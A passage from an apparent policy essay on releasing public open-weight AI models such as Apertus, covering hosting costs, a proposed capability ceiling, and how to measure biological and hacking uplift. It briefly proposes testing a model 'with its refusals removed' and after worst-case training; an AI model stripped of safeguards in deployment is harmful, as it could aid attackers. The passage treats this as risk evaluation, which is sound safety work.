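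Hosting a modest public model is affordable. If 100,000 people each used 20,000 tokens a day, the larger Apertus would need about 8 H100s at typical training efficiency, and perhaps 40 in practice because generating text is less efficient. CSCS already runs such a service for Swiss academics. But some of the best uses of Apertus depend on having the weights. The canton of Ticino uses it for an in-house service that translates sensitive government documents, and a Basel news outlet runs it in its own newsroom. For researchers, a host could allow experiments on a model's internal workings without releasing the weights, though it would have to stop anyone from copying them out piece by piece.

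A capability ceiling should have two parts. The first would compare the model, after worst-case training like OpenAI's, with the best open model already available. The second would be a fixed level that no release may exceed, regardless of what others have published, so that the baseline can't rise indefinitely. Governments would have to impose this ceiling on themselves for now because, according to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework doesn't cover open models.

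Rules that reward openness could make it harder for a public developer to withhold parts of an AI system for safety. For example, an international standard is used to certify "digital public goods", such as open software that serves development goals. The foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* warns that requiring full openness of an AI system's data and weights could invite misuse. No AI system has yet been recognized under the standard, so its maintainers still have time to allow public developers to withhold something for safety.

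Filtering the biological data and publishing everything else seems sensible for a general model as far behind the frontier as Apertus. A specialized biology model or a model near the frontier should start on a public host, and its weights should be released only if it stays under both parts of the ceiling.

### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would compare three groups of novices in a laboratory. The first would have only the internet, the second would have the best open model already available, and the third would have the new public model with its refusals removed. The difference in performance between the second and third groups would measure the marginal risk of releasing the new model. If the third group did no better than the second, the public body would have fairly good grounds to publish it.

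Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one by Hong and colleagues. If about 6 percent of people complete the tasks without the new model, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They could use fewer people by counting success on individual tasks, or by running the trial only for models that scored worryingly well on written tests. They should also use harmless stand-ins for any dangerous material.

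Hacking ability is much cheaper to measure. AISI estimated that a long run of GLM-5.2 on its simulated company network cost about $46, so ten runs of a new model at similar prices would cost less than $500. Government testers already track the baseline. CAISI, the US center for AI standards, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model when it came out, though it was well behind the best closed American models.

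The baseline also depends on companies continuing to release open models. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 would be Meta's last open model family, and Chinese developers could also stop, either by choice or because their government requires it. Existing open models would remain available, but a public model that kept improving would eventually overtake them. After that, each new version would give attackers capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere, even if it was still years behind the best closed models.
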